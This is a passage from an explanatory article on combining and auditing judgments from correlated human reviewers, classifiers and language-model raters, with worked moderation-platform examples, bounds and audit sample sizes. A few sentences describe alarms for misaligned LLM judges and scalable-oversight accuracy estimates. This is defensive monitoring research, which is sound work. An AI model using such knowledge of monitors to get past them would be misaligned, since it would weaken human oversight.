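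The paper gives an example in which ignoring the dependence between raters reverses the answer. Raters 1 and 3 are similar models that usually vote alike, and rater 2 tends to differ from them. Before the votes are counted, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Rater 1 votes "no" while raters 2 and 3 vote "yes". Multiplying the raters' individual error rates gives "yes" a probability of 96.8%, even though each rate is accurate. The correct probability is 3.8%, because raters 2 and 3 both vote "yes" in only about 0.03% of cases when the truth is "yes", compared with 0.9% when it is "no".

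The example is extreme because raters 1 and 3 are usually wrong and these votes occur in only one case in 400. Over all eight possible combinations of votes, ignoring the dependence lowers accuracy from about 86% to 84%. It distorts the stated probability in such a case much more than it reduces overall accuracy.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding more raters may not help. In their model, each rater is better than chance, but on some positive cases the whole group leans towards "no". If half of all cases are positive and the group leans towards "no" on a fifth of those, a method that assumes independence is still wrong on 10% of cases, however many raters there are. A rule that accounts for the pattern can approach zero errors, because in this model such strong agreement occurs only on positive cases.

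They then tested six language models as raters, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and fitted everything without labels:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same W for both answers | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

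The gains are large, but this comparison leaves out the best single model, which could have done even better. The theorems also assume the rules' parameters are known, and Balasubramanian and colleagues list guarantees for the fitted versions as future work.

The platform has too few raters for this method. Even if W is the same for both answers, three raters give only seven observed quantities for ten unknowns, while four give 15 for 15. If W can differ between the answers, the method needs at least five raters. Six raters would then give 63 observed quantities for 43 unknowns, though having enough observed quantities doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

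### Counting copies as one vote

Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, needs much less information. It sorts the raters into groups and divides the logarithm of each rater's evidence by the size of the rater's group. Without this step, three copies of a model that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 when they agree. Dividing each logarithm by three returns the odds to 4 to 1, the same as for one copy.

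The method groups raters either by base model, when that is known, or by how often they give the same answer. It starts with a weighted vote, then alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each rater's reliability, as Dawid–Skene does. Its name refers to belief propagation, which passes estimates back and forth between connected unknowns.

Berti-Equille tested 13 AI agents, built on five base models, on four benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, SciQ and ARC have school science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions whose wrong options are popular misconceptions. On a sample from MMLU, the six agents that used Llama 3.2 each answered 43% to 49% of the questions correctly, while the four that used Qwen2.5 each answered 76% to 83% correctly.

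| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | 96.9% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| BP-TD, grouped by base model | 71.6% | 97.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best single agent, chosen with labels | 82.3% | 97.6% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

On MMLU, Dawid–Skene matched the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. Dawid–Skene also ranked the agents almost backwards (rank correlation −0.62 with their true accuracy), while BP-TD with groups based on agreement ranked them nearly correctly (0.94). MMLU was the only benchmark on which BP-TD's gain over the majority was statistically significant. On 10,000 MMLU questions, the gain shrank from 9 points to 3.

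Almost all of the gain came from the weights. The first weighted vote was about as accurate as the final answers, so the later rounds were mainly useful for estimating reliability. An approximate Ising method for questions with several options scored 62.0% on MMLU, no better than majority vote, but Balasubramanian and colleagues tested a different version.

The weights reduce the largest group's influence, which helps only when that group is less accurate than the others. Berti-Equille repeated the comparison on 2,852 smaller selections of agents. On MMLU, when the largest group was weaker than the others, BP-TD beat the majority vote in 98% of random selections, typically by 10 points. When the largest group was the most accurate, BP-TD lost in 84% of random selections, typically by 3 points. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised the majority vote's accuracy from 61%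 to 81%, while BP-TD stayed at about 71% because it counted the copies as one vote.

An operator without labels can't tell which situation applies. Berti-Equille tried two statistics for this, including how often the largest group agrees with the other agents, and neither did much better than chance over all four benchmarks. On MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, using 20 labelled questions to choose one agent gave better answers than every combination method tested. All the agents were small local models, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

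Agreement can also be a poor basis for grouping raters. On the platform, the classifier agrees with A and B on 74% of posts each, with A because both are accurate and with B because they share errors. Grouping raters who agree on at least 70% of posts would give the classifier, the best of the three, the smallest weight. Knowing the true groups wouldn't help either. B and the classifier are right on 134 of the 190 posts where they both contradict A, but if they had half a vote each, they would only tie with A on all 190.

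Another way to use agreement is to compare raters with the current estimated answers and discount those who make the same errors. This is circular because if a group is large enough to win the vote, the method counts its mistakes as correct. The method failed when Berti-Equille added a group of artificial agents that always gave the same wrong answer, while grouping by base model kept accuracy at about 86%.

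### Asking people what others will answer

People who lack the same information make the same mistake, so even a large majority can be wrong. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. People who know something unusual can often foresee that most others will miss it.

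Their numerical example applies to a post containing the insult that is friendly in one community. Suppose 80% of reviewers would flag such a post if it broke the rule, and 70% would flag it even if it didn't. Before the review, the post is equally likely to break the rule or not, and all reviewers know these figures. The post is actually harmless, so 70% flag it and the majority is wrong.

A reviewer who flags the post puts the probability of a violation at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%, so they expect 0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 70% = 75.3% of reviewers to flag it. A reviewer who clears it puts the probability at 40% and expects 74% to flag it. The average prediction is 74.9%, but only 70% flag the post. "Harmless" is therefore more popular than reviewers predicted, and choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer gives the right result. If the post had broken the rule, 80% would have flagged it, the average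 prediction would have been 75.1%, and this method would have given "violation".

McCoy and Prelec's full model allows for noise in people's answers and predictions, and it estimates the unknown rates from both, even for a single question. They tested it on 490 questions from seven studies, about state capitals, art prices, skin lesions and general knowledge. The model made 27% fewer errors than a majority vote, and the simpler surprisingly popular rule was about as accurate as the model. Without the predictions, the model gave nearly the same results as a majority vote.

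Some of these questions favoured the method. The state capital questions always asked whether the state's most populous city was its capital. People often wrongly assume that it is, and better-informed people can anticipate this mistake.

The method requires respondents to understand how people with less information would answer, report this honestly, and roughly agree on how common each answer would be in either case. If everyone predicts an even split on every question, the predictions add nothing. The method also needs a fairly large group, and the platform has only two reviewers and a classifier. In the example, even with 50 people, the standard error of the vote share is 6.5 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap between prediction and outcome.

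*Beyond Majority Voting* adapts the idea to language models by replacing stated predictions with statistics on how often the models' answers occur together. In Berti-Equille's tests, this method scored 63.9% on MMLU, compared with 62.4% for majority voting, but 52.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 65.0%. Its theory assumes that the models' answers are conditionally independent, which is not true of agents built on the same base model.

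### Different explanations for the same answers

All these methods need some knowledge of how the raters depend on one another, and the answers alone may not supply it. Suppose half of all posts break the rule, and A and B agree on 62% of them, A and the classifier on 74%, and B and the classifier on 74%. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | A | B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 74.5% | 74.5% | 99% |
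| B and the classifier are wrong together on 7% of posts | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| A and the classifier are wrong together on 7% of posts | 70% | 80% | 90% |

If each rater is as accurate on violations as on harmless posts, all three explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of answers, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which reviewer is better or whether the classifier is wrong on 1% of posts or 10%.

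*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that in diagnostic testing, a model that assumes the wrong kind of dependence between tests can give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients who are sick. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is wrong. *Latent Class Analysis*, a later review of tests for a parasitic disease, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

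An operator can compare the estimates under several plausible forms of dependence, or use bounds that allow for any dependence, but the resulting range may be wide.

A few true labels help much more. According to the NIH, the US health research agency, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that when the truth is known for even a small percentage of cases, the estimates barely change with the assumed dependence between errors. In the table's example, the most useful posts to label are those where B and the classifier contradict A. B and the classifier are right on 99% of these posts if all errors are independent, on 97% if A shares errors with the classifier, and on 71% if B does. Labeling thirty of these posts would usually be enough to distinguish the last case from the other two.

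## When the target is the vote of an expert panel

The methods so far estimate a hidden fact. If the target is instead the verdict of the platform's five-person policy panel, the only reason to predict it is to save the members' time. Showalter and colleagues designed a method for this that starts from a classifier's probabilities, asks experts one at a time, and stops when the full panel's vote is predictable enough.

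### From the model's probability to a predicted vote

For each case, the method uses a Dirichlet distribution to describe the likely share of experts who would give each answer. The distribution has one positive weight per answer, which acts like a number of votes already cast for that answer.

1. Set the starting weight of each answer k to α_k = θg_k + φ. Here g_k is the model's probability for k after a calibration correction, θ is the number of expert votes that the model is worth, and φ is a small amount that every answer receives.
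2. Predict the votes still to come. The chance that the next expert gives answer k is k's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Each simulated vote adds 1 to the weight of its answer before the next one. Over many simulations, the share in which an answer wins is its probability of being the verdict.
3. If the highest of these probabilities exceeds a chosen threshold, stop and predict that answer. Otherwise ask a randomly chosen expert, add 1 to the weight of the answer given, and return to step 2.
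4. After each case, re-estimate θ, φ and the calibration correction from all the votes collected so far.

The calibration correction raises the model's probability for each class to a power τ_k, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If every class has the same τ, this is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/τ.

Fitting the method requires no labels except the panel's votes, and the full panel never has to vote on a case. But a case with no votes adds nothing to the fit. If the starting settings give the model too much weight, the method may never collect the votes that would correct them.

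### A case with five experts

Suppose the classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of breaking the rule, and its prediction counts as four votes. Without φ and the calibration correction, the starting weights are 3.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no".

If the first expert votes yes, the weights become 4.6 and 0.4. The majority can then be "no" only if at most one of the other four experts votes yes. The chance that none of them does is

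0.4/5 × 1.4/6 × 2.4/7 × 3.4/8 = 0.3%,

and the chance that exactly one does is 1.5%, so the majority will be "yes" with probability 98%. If the first expert votes no, "yes" needs at least three of the remaining four votes. The chance of exactly three is 31% and the chance of four is 36%, which gives 67%.

| Votes so far | Weights: yes / no | Chance that the majority is yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 / 0.4 | 95.2% |
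| Yes | 4.6 / 0.4 | 98.3% |
| No | 3.6 / 1.4 | 67.3% |
| No, yes | 4.6 / 1.4 | 82.8% |
| No, yes, yes | 5.6 / 1.4 | 94.0% |
| No, no | 3.6 / 2.4 | 27.6% |

With a threshold of 97%, the operator asks one expert and stops after a yes, which happens on 90% of such posts. After a no, the operator has to keep asking until three experts agree. If the weights are right, this takes an average of 1.3 votes per post and gets the panel's verdict wrong on 1.6% of posts. Always asking until three experts agree would take an average of 3.3 votes per post. With a threshold of 95%, the operator would ask nobody, because the starting probability is 95.2%.

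The result depends heavily on θ. One "no" vote would lower the probability of a "yes" majority from 98% to 89% if the model were worth 20 votes, and from 92% to 34% if it were worth a single vote.

θ also reflects how alike the experts are. At θ = 4, two experts' votes on posts like this one have a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation rises as θ falls. Shared errors, which spoil estimates of a hidden fact, therefore make a panel's vote easier to predict, because one expert's answer is a better guide to the others'.

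Showalter and colleagues also tried a simpler version that treats the panel as infinitely large. This approximation can be far off when the panel has only five experts. After one expert votes no, it gives an 86% chance of a "yes" majority instead of 67%, partly because one vote is a fifth of the real panel but a negligible share of an infinite one.

### Tests on image datasets

Showalter and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10H, with panels of 3 and 50, and on ImageNet-16H, with panels of 3 and 6. The classifiers matched the panel's verdict on roughly 50%, 70% or 85% of images. The researchers compared the error rates with those of three simpler schemes at equal numbers of queries. One scheme queried a random number of people, one queried more people when the classifier's probabilities were more spread out, and one was adapted from an existing method for choosing among models.

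On ImageNet-16H, both versions made fewer errors than all three schemes at every budget. On CIFAR-10H, the infinite-panel version did much better than the schemes, while the exact version sometimes barely beat random querying with 50 experts. The infinite-panel version was more consistent despite its cruder assumption, possibly because the exact version has to estimate its fit by simulation, which adds noise.

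They also switched from clean to very noisy images halfway through a sequence, and their methods lost less accuracy than the simpler schemes. The infinite-panel version queried more people after the switch, but a version with fixed weights had nearly the same error rates, so learning the weights mainly changed when the queries happened. In another test, the experts became unavailable after a period of voting. The learned corrections then made the classifier 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than it was on its own, with the largest gains for weak classifiers.

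Like Kerrigan and colleagues' results on the same datasets, these are now mostly of historical interest.

### Experts who are not interchangeable

The method treats all experts alike, so it can decide how many to ask but not whom. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by giving each expert hidden scores for the possible answers and estimating how the scores of different experts and the classifier are correlated. If two radiologists nearly always agree, the second one's vote adds little once the first has voted. The new method therefore asks the expert whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the verdict.

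They tested this on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled as normal or abnormal. The method predicted every majority vote correctly with 2.55 queries per image, compared with 3.16 for an adapted version of the earlier method. On colon images with three pathologists, the figures were 1.58 and 1.82. An operator wouldn't know in advance which threshold gives zero errors, but the average gap between the method's estimates of its error and the true error was generally below one percentage point.

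Kelly and colleagues adapted the Bayesian rule of Kerrigan and colleagues as another comparison, and it still made errors after every expert had been asked. The rule assumes that each expert's answer is an imperfect indication of a separate truth, so it can choose one pathologist's answer over the answer shared by the other two. That is always a mistake when the target is the majority vote, though it can be sensible when the target is the disease itself.

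Because the method predicts each expert's vote, it can also handle other voting rules. For a rare and deadly disease, a hospital might order more tests if any one radiologist sees signs of it.

### Language models as predictors of a panel

For text, an operator would now probably use a language model instead of the classifier. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to θ for such models. The researchers asked models to estimate, for example, what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 women per comment. Over 120 comments, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

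Amin and colleagues estimated the average opinion of a large group, which is easier to estimate than a small panel's majority. An estimate that is ten points too low still predicts the right majority when 90% of people would say yes, but predicts the wrong one when 55% would. They also expect people to remain necessary for very specific or under-represented groups, and a company's policy panel is a very specific group.

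Models can come close to an individual expert at matching a panel. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models judged answers to medical questions. The best model's agreement with the physicians' consensus was 0.694 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A physician compared with the consensus of the others scored 0.709. But physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, while seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of cases.

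Models are worst at predicting a panel's vote when the panel is divided. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models agreed with physicians in 94% of comparisons where the physicians had a strong consensus and in 21% where they had a moderate one. Similarly, in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), majority votes of models matched human majorities well on clearly defined categories of election-related posts, but less well on satire.

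Agreement among several models doesn't solve this. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models all judged 31 medical responses appropriate, but the clinicians' consensus agreed on only 71% of them. An operator who counted the four models as four separate votes would skip the panel on many cases where it would have disagreed with them.

To decide when to ask the panel, the operator needs a model that can predict how divided the panel will be as well as which answer will win. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared asking a model what share of people would say yes with running it ten times and counting its answers. On items that had closely divided people, asking for the share was better in 98% of comparisons, but counting answers was usually better at predicting the majority label.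 Models trained to reason on problems with a single right answer also did worse on the divided items than comparable models without that training.

The panel has to vote without seeing the model's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), the majority labels of five annotators overlapped much more with GPT-4's suggestions when the annotators had seen them. Showing a panel the prediction can therefore change the verdict being predicted and make the model look more accurate than it is.

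### Whether a vote can count as the truth

The main objection to this target is that most of the panel can make the same mistake, for example by misreading an insult that one community uses in a friendly way. A model that predicts the panel well will then flag the same harmless posts, with high confidence and almost no measured error. The surprisingly popular rule of McCoy and Prelec can overrule a mistaken majority, which is an advantage if the target is a fact but an error by definition if the target is the vote.

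More votes from the same people won't expose a mistake they all share. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), which checks judges for logically inconsistent results, acknowledges that no such check can detect when all the experts agree on a wrong answer. An outside expert can help. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert who couldn't see the crowd's labels judged 120 TikTok items for hate speech, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. These figures don't show who was right when the expert and the majority disagreed.

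Defenders of the panel target can reply that, for many rules, there is no correct answer beyond the panel's verdict. On this view, a post counts as harassment on a platform because the people with authority to apply the policy would say so. Moderation practice partly works this way. *CoPE* (2025) describes models trained to predict what human reviewers would decide under policies written to leave as little as possible to personal judgement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses policy specialists' labels as ground truth.

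The reply is convincing for borderline uses of vague terms, but much less so when a rule depends on facts, such as whether a photograph is genuine or what a word means in a particular community. The panel can get those facts wrong, and a platform that allows appeals accepts this. Even in the system *CoPE* describes, frontline reviewers pass some cases to specialist teams. An operator can choose between the targets by asking whether new evidence about a post would be a reason to reverse the panel's verdict. If so, the vote is only a proxy for the right answer, and predicting it accurately isn't enough.

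The verdict can also depend on who sits on the panel. If 60% of all qualified reviewers would flag a post, a randomly drawn panel of five flags it 68% of the time, and two such panels reach different verdicts 43% of the time. Nobody who sees only the post can predict these verdicts with more than 68% accuracy. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. A low score against a divided panel is therefore weak evidence that a model judges badly.

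### Keeping the disagreement

A single verdict doesn't show whether the panel voted 5–0 or 3–2. Stutz and colleagues give an example in which this kind of difference could matter to a patient. Six dermatologists looked at photographs of a skin lesion, and each ranked the conditions they considered possible. Five listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels.

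The usual procedure gives each condition 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, then keeps only the condition with the most points. If tied conditions share a rank, hemangioma wins by 3.5 points to 3.3. A classifier whose three suggestions include hemangioma but not melanoma then counts as fully correct.

Stutz and colleagues instead keep a distribution over conditions. Because six opinions don't determine it exactly, they draw many distributions that fit the rankings and score the classifier against the top condition in each. In the example, the classifier that left out melanoma was right in 70% of draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A classifier that listed both conditions was right in at least 99% of draws under both models.

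In the full dataset of 419 conditions, the top condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. A classifier's measured accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on the draw, enough to change which of two similar classifiers looks better. The results also depend on how much one trusts the dermatologists. The method cannot determine this, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of trust levels. More or better-trained dermatologists would reduce the uncertainty from their mistakes, but not the uncertainty from photographs with too little information.

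*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement to decide when a model should give no answer. In its example, three annotators label an insulting sentence as hate and two do not. The majority label is "hate". The paper's softer label gives "hate" 0.73, although only 60% of the annotators chose it, because the softmax formula exaggerates small margins.

Their method trains one model on majority labels and a second to predict how a crowd would divide. If the two sets of probabilities are far apart, the first model abstains. Under this rule alone, the first model would still answer when both models are evenly split, so most of the best-performing versions add a penalty for the first model's uncertainty.

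Khurana and colleagues tested the method on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with 100 human labels per item. The best version could answer 36% of the 312 test items at 90% accuracy against the majority label, compared with 8% for a plain confidence threshold. On hate speech, where they had to predict the crowd's judgments from models of individual annotators, the method did no better than the threshold on the main test set. It did better than the threshold on three other hate speech datasets, but they report results for the group of annotators that worked best on each, which inflates the improvement.

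If the platform's model abstained on divided posts, the panel would mostly vote on posts where the verdict depends most on which members are present. If the operator recorded the split along with the verdict, it could, for example, make a 3–2 removal easier to appeal than a 5–0 one. Predicting such splits takes far more data than most projects collect. Khurana and colleagues needed either about 100 labels per item or annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 items.

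## Checking accuracy with bounds, partial answers and small labelled samples

An operator who has combined several judgments still has to find out how often the result is right. The label-free accuracy estimates described so far all assume something about how the raters' errors are related. Without such an assumption, the answers alone rule out only a few possibilities.

### What disagreement proves

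When two raters give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so that case can't make one of them more accurate than the other. Two raters' accuracies therefore differ by at most their disagreement rate. Reviewer A and the classifier disagree on 26% of posts, so their accuracies are at most 26 points apart. (The true gap is 10 points.)

With yes-or-no questions, exactly one of the two is right in every disagreement. If d is the disagreement rate and x is the share of cases on which both are wrong, their average accuracy is

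1 − d/2 − x.

The operator can observe d but not x, which could be anything from 0 to 1 − d. With 10% disagreement, average accuracy is therefore at most 95% but could be as low as 5%. For A and the classifier, the upper limit is 87%, and their true average is 85% because they are both wrong on 2% of posts. With more than two possible answers, the upper limit still holds, but two raters who disagree can both be wrong, so the lower limit drops to zero.

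*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build alarms. If the operator requires every rater to be at least 90% accurate, the 26% disagreement proves that A or the classifier falls short. According to *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, such an alarm has no false positives. But it doesn't show which rater falls short.

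The same logic applies to human experts. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that people agree on about 80% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie. If every comparison has one right verdict, two judges who agree 80% of the time have an average accuracy of at most 90%. Even a single judge's totals for each verdict limit how many it could have got right. On a test of 25 comparisons, GPT-4 called only three ties, so if eight were really ties, it missed at least five.

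A slightly tighter limit applies to two models that come from the same training procedure. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, train one program on two independent samples and prove that its expected error rate is at least

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2,

which is 5.3% for 10% disagreement. The limit rises above 5% because two versions that err by chance will sometimes err on the same case. It is still only a lower limit, and a program that gives the same answer to everything never disagrees with itself.

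In the experiments, error estimates based on disagreement were too low when the training examples were a random sample. They were much more accurate when an algorithm had picked the most informative examples to label. Those examples tend to be hard, so cross-validation, which tests a program on held-back training examples, greatly overestimated the error on ordinary cases.

Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained the same deep network twice with different random seeds and found that the two versions' disagreement rate was very close to their error rate. In principle, it could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. They observed this in pairs of similar networks, so an operator can't apply it to a person and a model. For example, A and the classifier disagree on 26% of posts, but their average error rate is 15%.

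### Why high agreement doesn't mean high accuracy

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the agreement rate and c is the rate expected if the two raters' answers were unrelated. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance but not for shared mistakes. When reviewer B and the classifier were both wrong on 3% of posts, they agreed on 66% and their kappa was 0.23. When they were both wrong on 7%, they agreed on 74% and their kappa rose to 0.41, although neither had become more accurate.

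Two copies of the same model have a kappa of 1 however often they are wrong. Reversing all of both raters' answers leaves kappa unchanged, even if it makes two accurate raters inaccurate. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. A and the classifier have a kappa of 0.37 on the platform, but it would be 0.48 if half of all posts broke the rule and both raters' error rates stayed the same.

Kappa therefore measures how consistent raters are. Low agreement on a question with one right answer shows that someone is often wrong. High agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the operator has another reason to think the raters don't make the same mistakes.

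### When errors can be related in any way

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study what can be inferred from a set of language models' answers without assuming anything about how the models' errors are related. They show that the answers alone give no information about prevalence, the share θ of cases that are truly positive.

The proof takes one line. Let u be a pattern of answers, such as "the first two models flag the post and the third clears it". Let q₁(u) be how often this pattern occurs among violations, and q₀(u) how often it occurs among harmless posts. The frequency that the operator observes is then

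p(u) = (1 − θ) q₀(u) + θ q₁(u).

If q₀ and q₁ both equal p, the right-hand side becomes (1 − θ)p(u) + θp(u), which is p(u) for every value of θ. The data therefore fit equally well whether 0%, 20% or 100% of posts break the rule.

In this solution, the models' answers are unrelated to the truth. The models still agree with one another, for example because they all react to an angry tone that is equally common in violations and harmless posts. The proof still works if we add models or ask each one repeatedly, because this only makes the patterns longer.

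Assuming conditional independence rules this solution out. Under that assumption, raters whose answers had nothing to do with the truth would agree only as often as chance predicts, and A and B agree more often than that. Weaker assumptions don't rule it out. For example, the operator might assume that violations get at least as many flags as harmless posts, but that still allows the two to get equal numbers, as they do in this solution.

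Chen and colleagues also prove that a larger sample can't solve this. Suppose a procedure always produces an interval, and the interval is guaranteed to contain the true prevalence 95% of the time, however the errors are related. The interval must run from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

If we have only the classifier's flags, its accuracy could also be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the same flags could match the truth on every post or on none.

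### Bounds from minimum error rates

Useful limits return once the operator knows something about a rater's accuracy from outside the data. Suppose a model flags a share w of all posts, its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b. Chen and colleagues show that

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1 if they fall outside that range.

Suppose a model flags 40% of posts, with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.9. It catches at least 80% of violations, so violations can't exceed 0.4/0.8 = 50% of posts. It wrongly flags at most 10% of harmless posts, so violations must make up at least (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 33% of posts. At that lower bound, the model would flag every violation (33% of posts) and a tenth of the remaining 67%, which adds up to 40%.

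The range is wide because 0.8 and 0.9 are only minimum values. If they were the exact rates, prevalence would be 43%. With several raters, the operator can calculate a range for each and keep the overlap. This works however the raters' errors are related. For the platform's classifier, minimum rates of 90% give a range of 18% to 29%. The reviewers don't narrow it, because A's range of 15% to 40% and B's range of 11% to 54% both contain it.

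The operator can also calibrate a pattern of answers, such as a flag from all three raters, instead of a single rater. About 10.6% of the platform's posts fit this pattern. If an earlier check showed that at least 90% of such posts are violations, the prevalence of violations must be at least 9.5%. This lower bound doesn't depend on the raters' individual error rates, but it gives little information about posts on which they disagree.

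Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,000 chatbot responses that experts had classified as toxic or not. The true share of toxic responses was 65.0%. The raters were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. Their sensitivities were 80%, 66% and 35%, respectively, and their specificities ranged from 85% to 87%.

| Information used | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|
| Each model's flag rate, sensitivity and specificity | 49.7%–70.7% |
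| The same, with cautious lower limits for sensitivity and specificity | 46.8%–74.4% |
| Only the number of models that flagged each response, with average error rates | 34.8%–73.1% |

All three ranges contain the true value. A majority vote of the three models flagged 48.0% of the responses, which is 17 points too low. GPT-4 alone determined both ends of the first range. Without it, the range would have been 39.1% to 73.0%.

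The third row shows what an operator loses by storing only vote counts. Two flags from the better models are stronger evidence than two flags that include Claude-2's, but the count is two in both cases. Only the counts were available for a further 28,194 responses, and the bounds ran from 55.4% to 100%.

These models are old, so their error rates are not a guide to those of current models. The test was also easier than real use, because Chen and colleagues measured sensitivity and specificity on the same 1,000 responses to which they applied the bounds. An operator would have to measure them on one set of posts and assume that the minimum values still hold on another. If the classifier's sensitivity were below the assumed minimum on the second set, the true prevalence could be above the upper limit.

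### Experts who can only rule out an answer

Measuring error rates requires labels, and sometimes no expert can supply a complete one. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial answers.

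Suppose the platform also has to decide which of four rules each violation breaks, and employs one specialist for each rule. For every post in the sample, the operator picks one of the four rules at random and asks its specialist whether the post breaks it. The specialist says yes in a quarter of cases, which gives the post a complete label, and otherwise three possible rules remain.

If the system's answer is right, it is never the option that the specialist ruled out. If the system is wrong, it chose one of three wrong options, and the specialist ruled out a random one of those three, so the two match a third of the time. With r as the share of ruled-out labels that match the system's answer,

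accuracy = 1 − 3r.

If the system chose the ruled-out option in 5% of these cases, its estimated accuracy is 100% − 3 × 5% = 85%. For K options, the factor 3 becomes K − 1. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated samples.

The formula requires every wrong option to have the same chance of being ruled out, so the operator picks the specialist at random. If experts could rule out whichever option they found easiest, the formula would no longer hold. Suppose the system is wrong on 20% of posts and always picks the most plausible wrong option when it errs. If experts ruled out that option in only a tenth of cases instead of a third, r would be 2% and the estimated accuracy would be 94% instead of 80%.

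The specialists' mistakes also affect the measured accuracy. If they wrongly reject the correct option one time in ten, a system that is right 85% of the time appears to be right only 77%. Yin and colleagues mention biased answers, uncertain answers and overlapping fields of expertise as problems for extensions of the method.

Partial answers also contain less information than full ones. With K options, n ruled-out labels and accuracy A, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for n ordinary labels. Matching the precision of ordinary labels therefore takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out ones. This ratio is 3.4 with four options and 85% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

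Yin and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. On medical exam questions with four options, accuracy estimates from 300 ruled-out labels averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as the accuracy measured with the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the estimates averaged 77.0% and the measured accuracy was 78.0%, but a single estimate had a standard error of about eight points. Combining an estimate from 300 ordinary labels with one from about nine times as many ruled-out labels, and giving more weight to the more precise estimate, produced a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary labels alone.

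No specialist took part in these tests. The researchers produced the ruled-out labels from the answer keys, so every label was correct and every option was equally likely to come up. The tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that a cardiologist can reliably recognise every case that isn't heart disease.

### How many labels an audit needs

If experts can give full answers, the simplest check is an audit sample of randomly chosen cases. For a system with accuracy p, the number of labels needed to estimate it within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

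n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

At 90% accuracy and a margin of three points, this comes to 384 labels. A margin of one point takes about 3,460. The number hardly depends on whether the platform has a hundred thousand posts or a billion, and the calculation requires no assumption about how the raters' errors are related.

The sample has to be random and separate from the posts used for fitting. The labels also have to be more accurate than the judgments they check. If the auditors are wrong on 5% of posts, independently of the system, a system that is right 90% of the time will match their labels only 86% of the time. If the auditors tend to make the same mistakes as the system, the measured accuracy will be too high.

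An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on rare cases. On the platform, 384 random posts would include about 77 violations, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% within seven points. If only one post in 1,000 broke the rule, the sample would probably contain no violations, and a system that cleared everything would look perfect. The operator would then have to sample more heavily from posts with high classifier scores and weight each sampled post to correct for its chance of selection.

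### Comparing two systems

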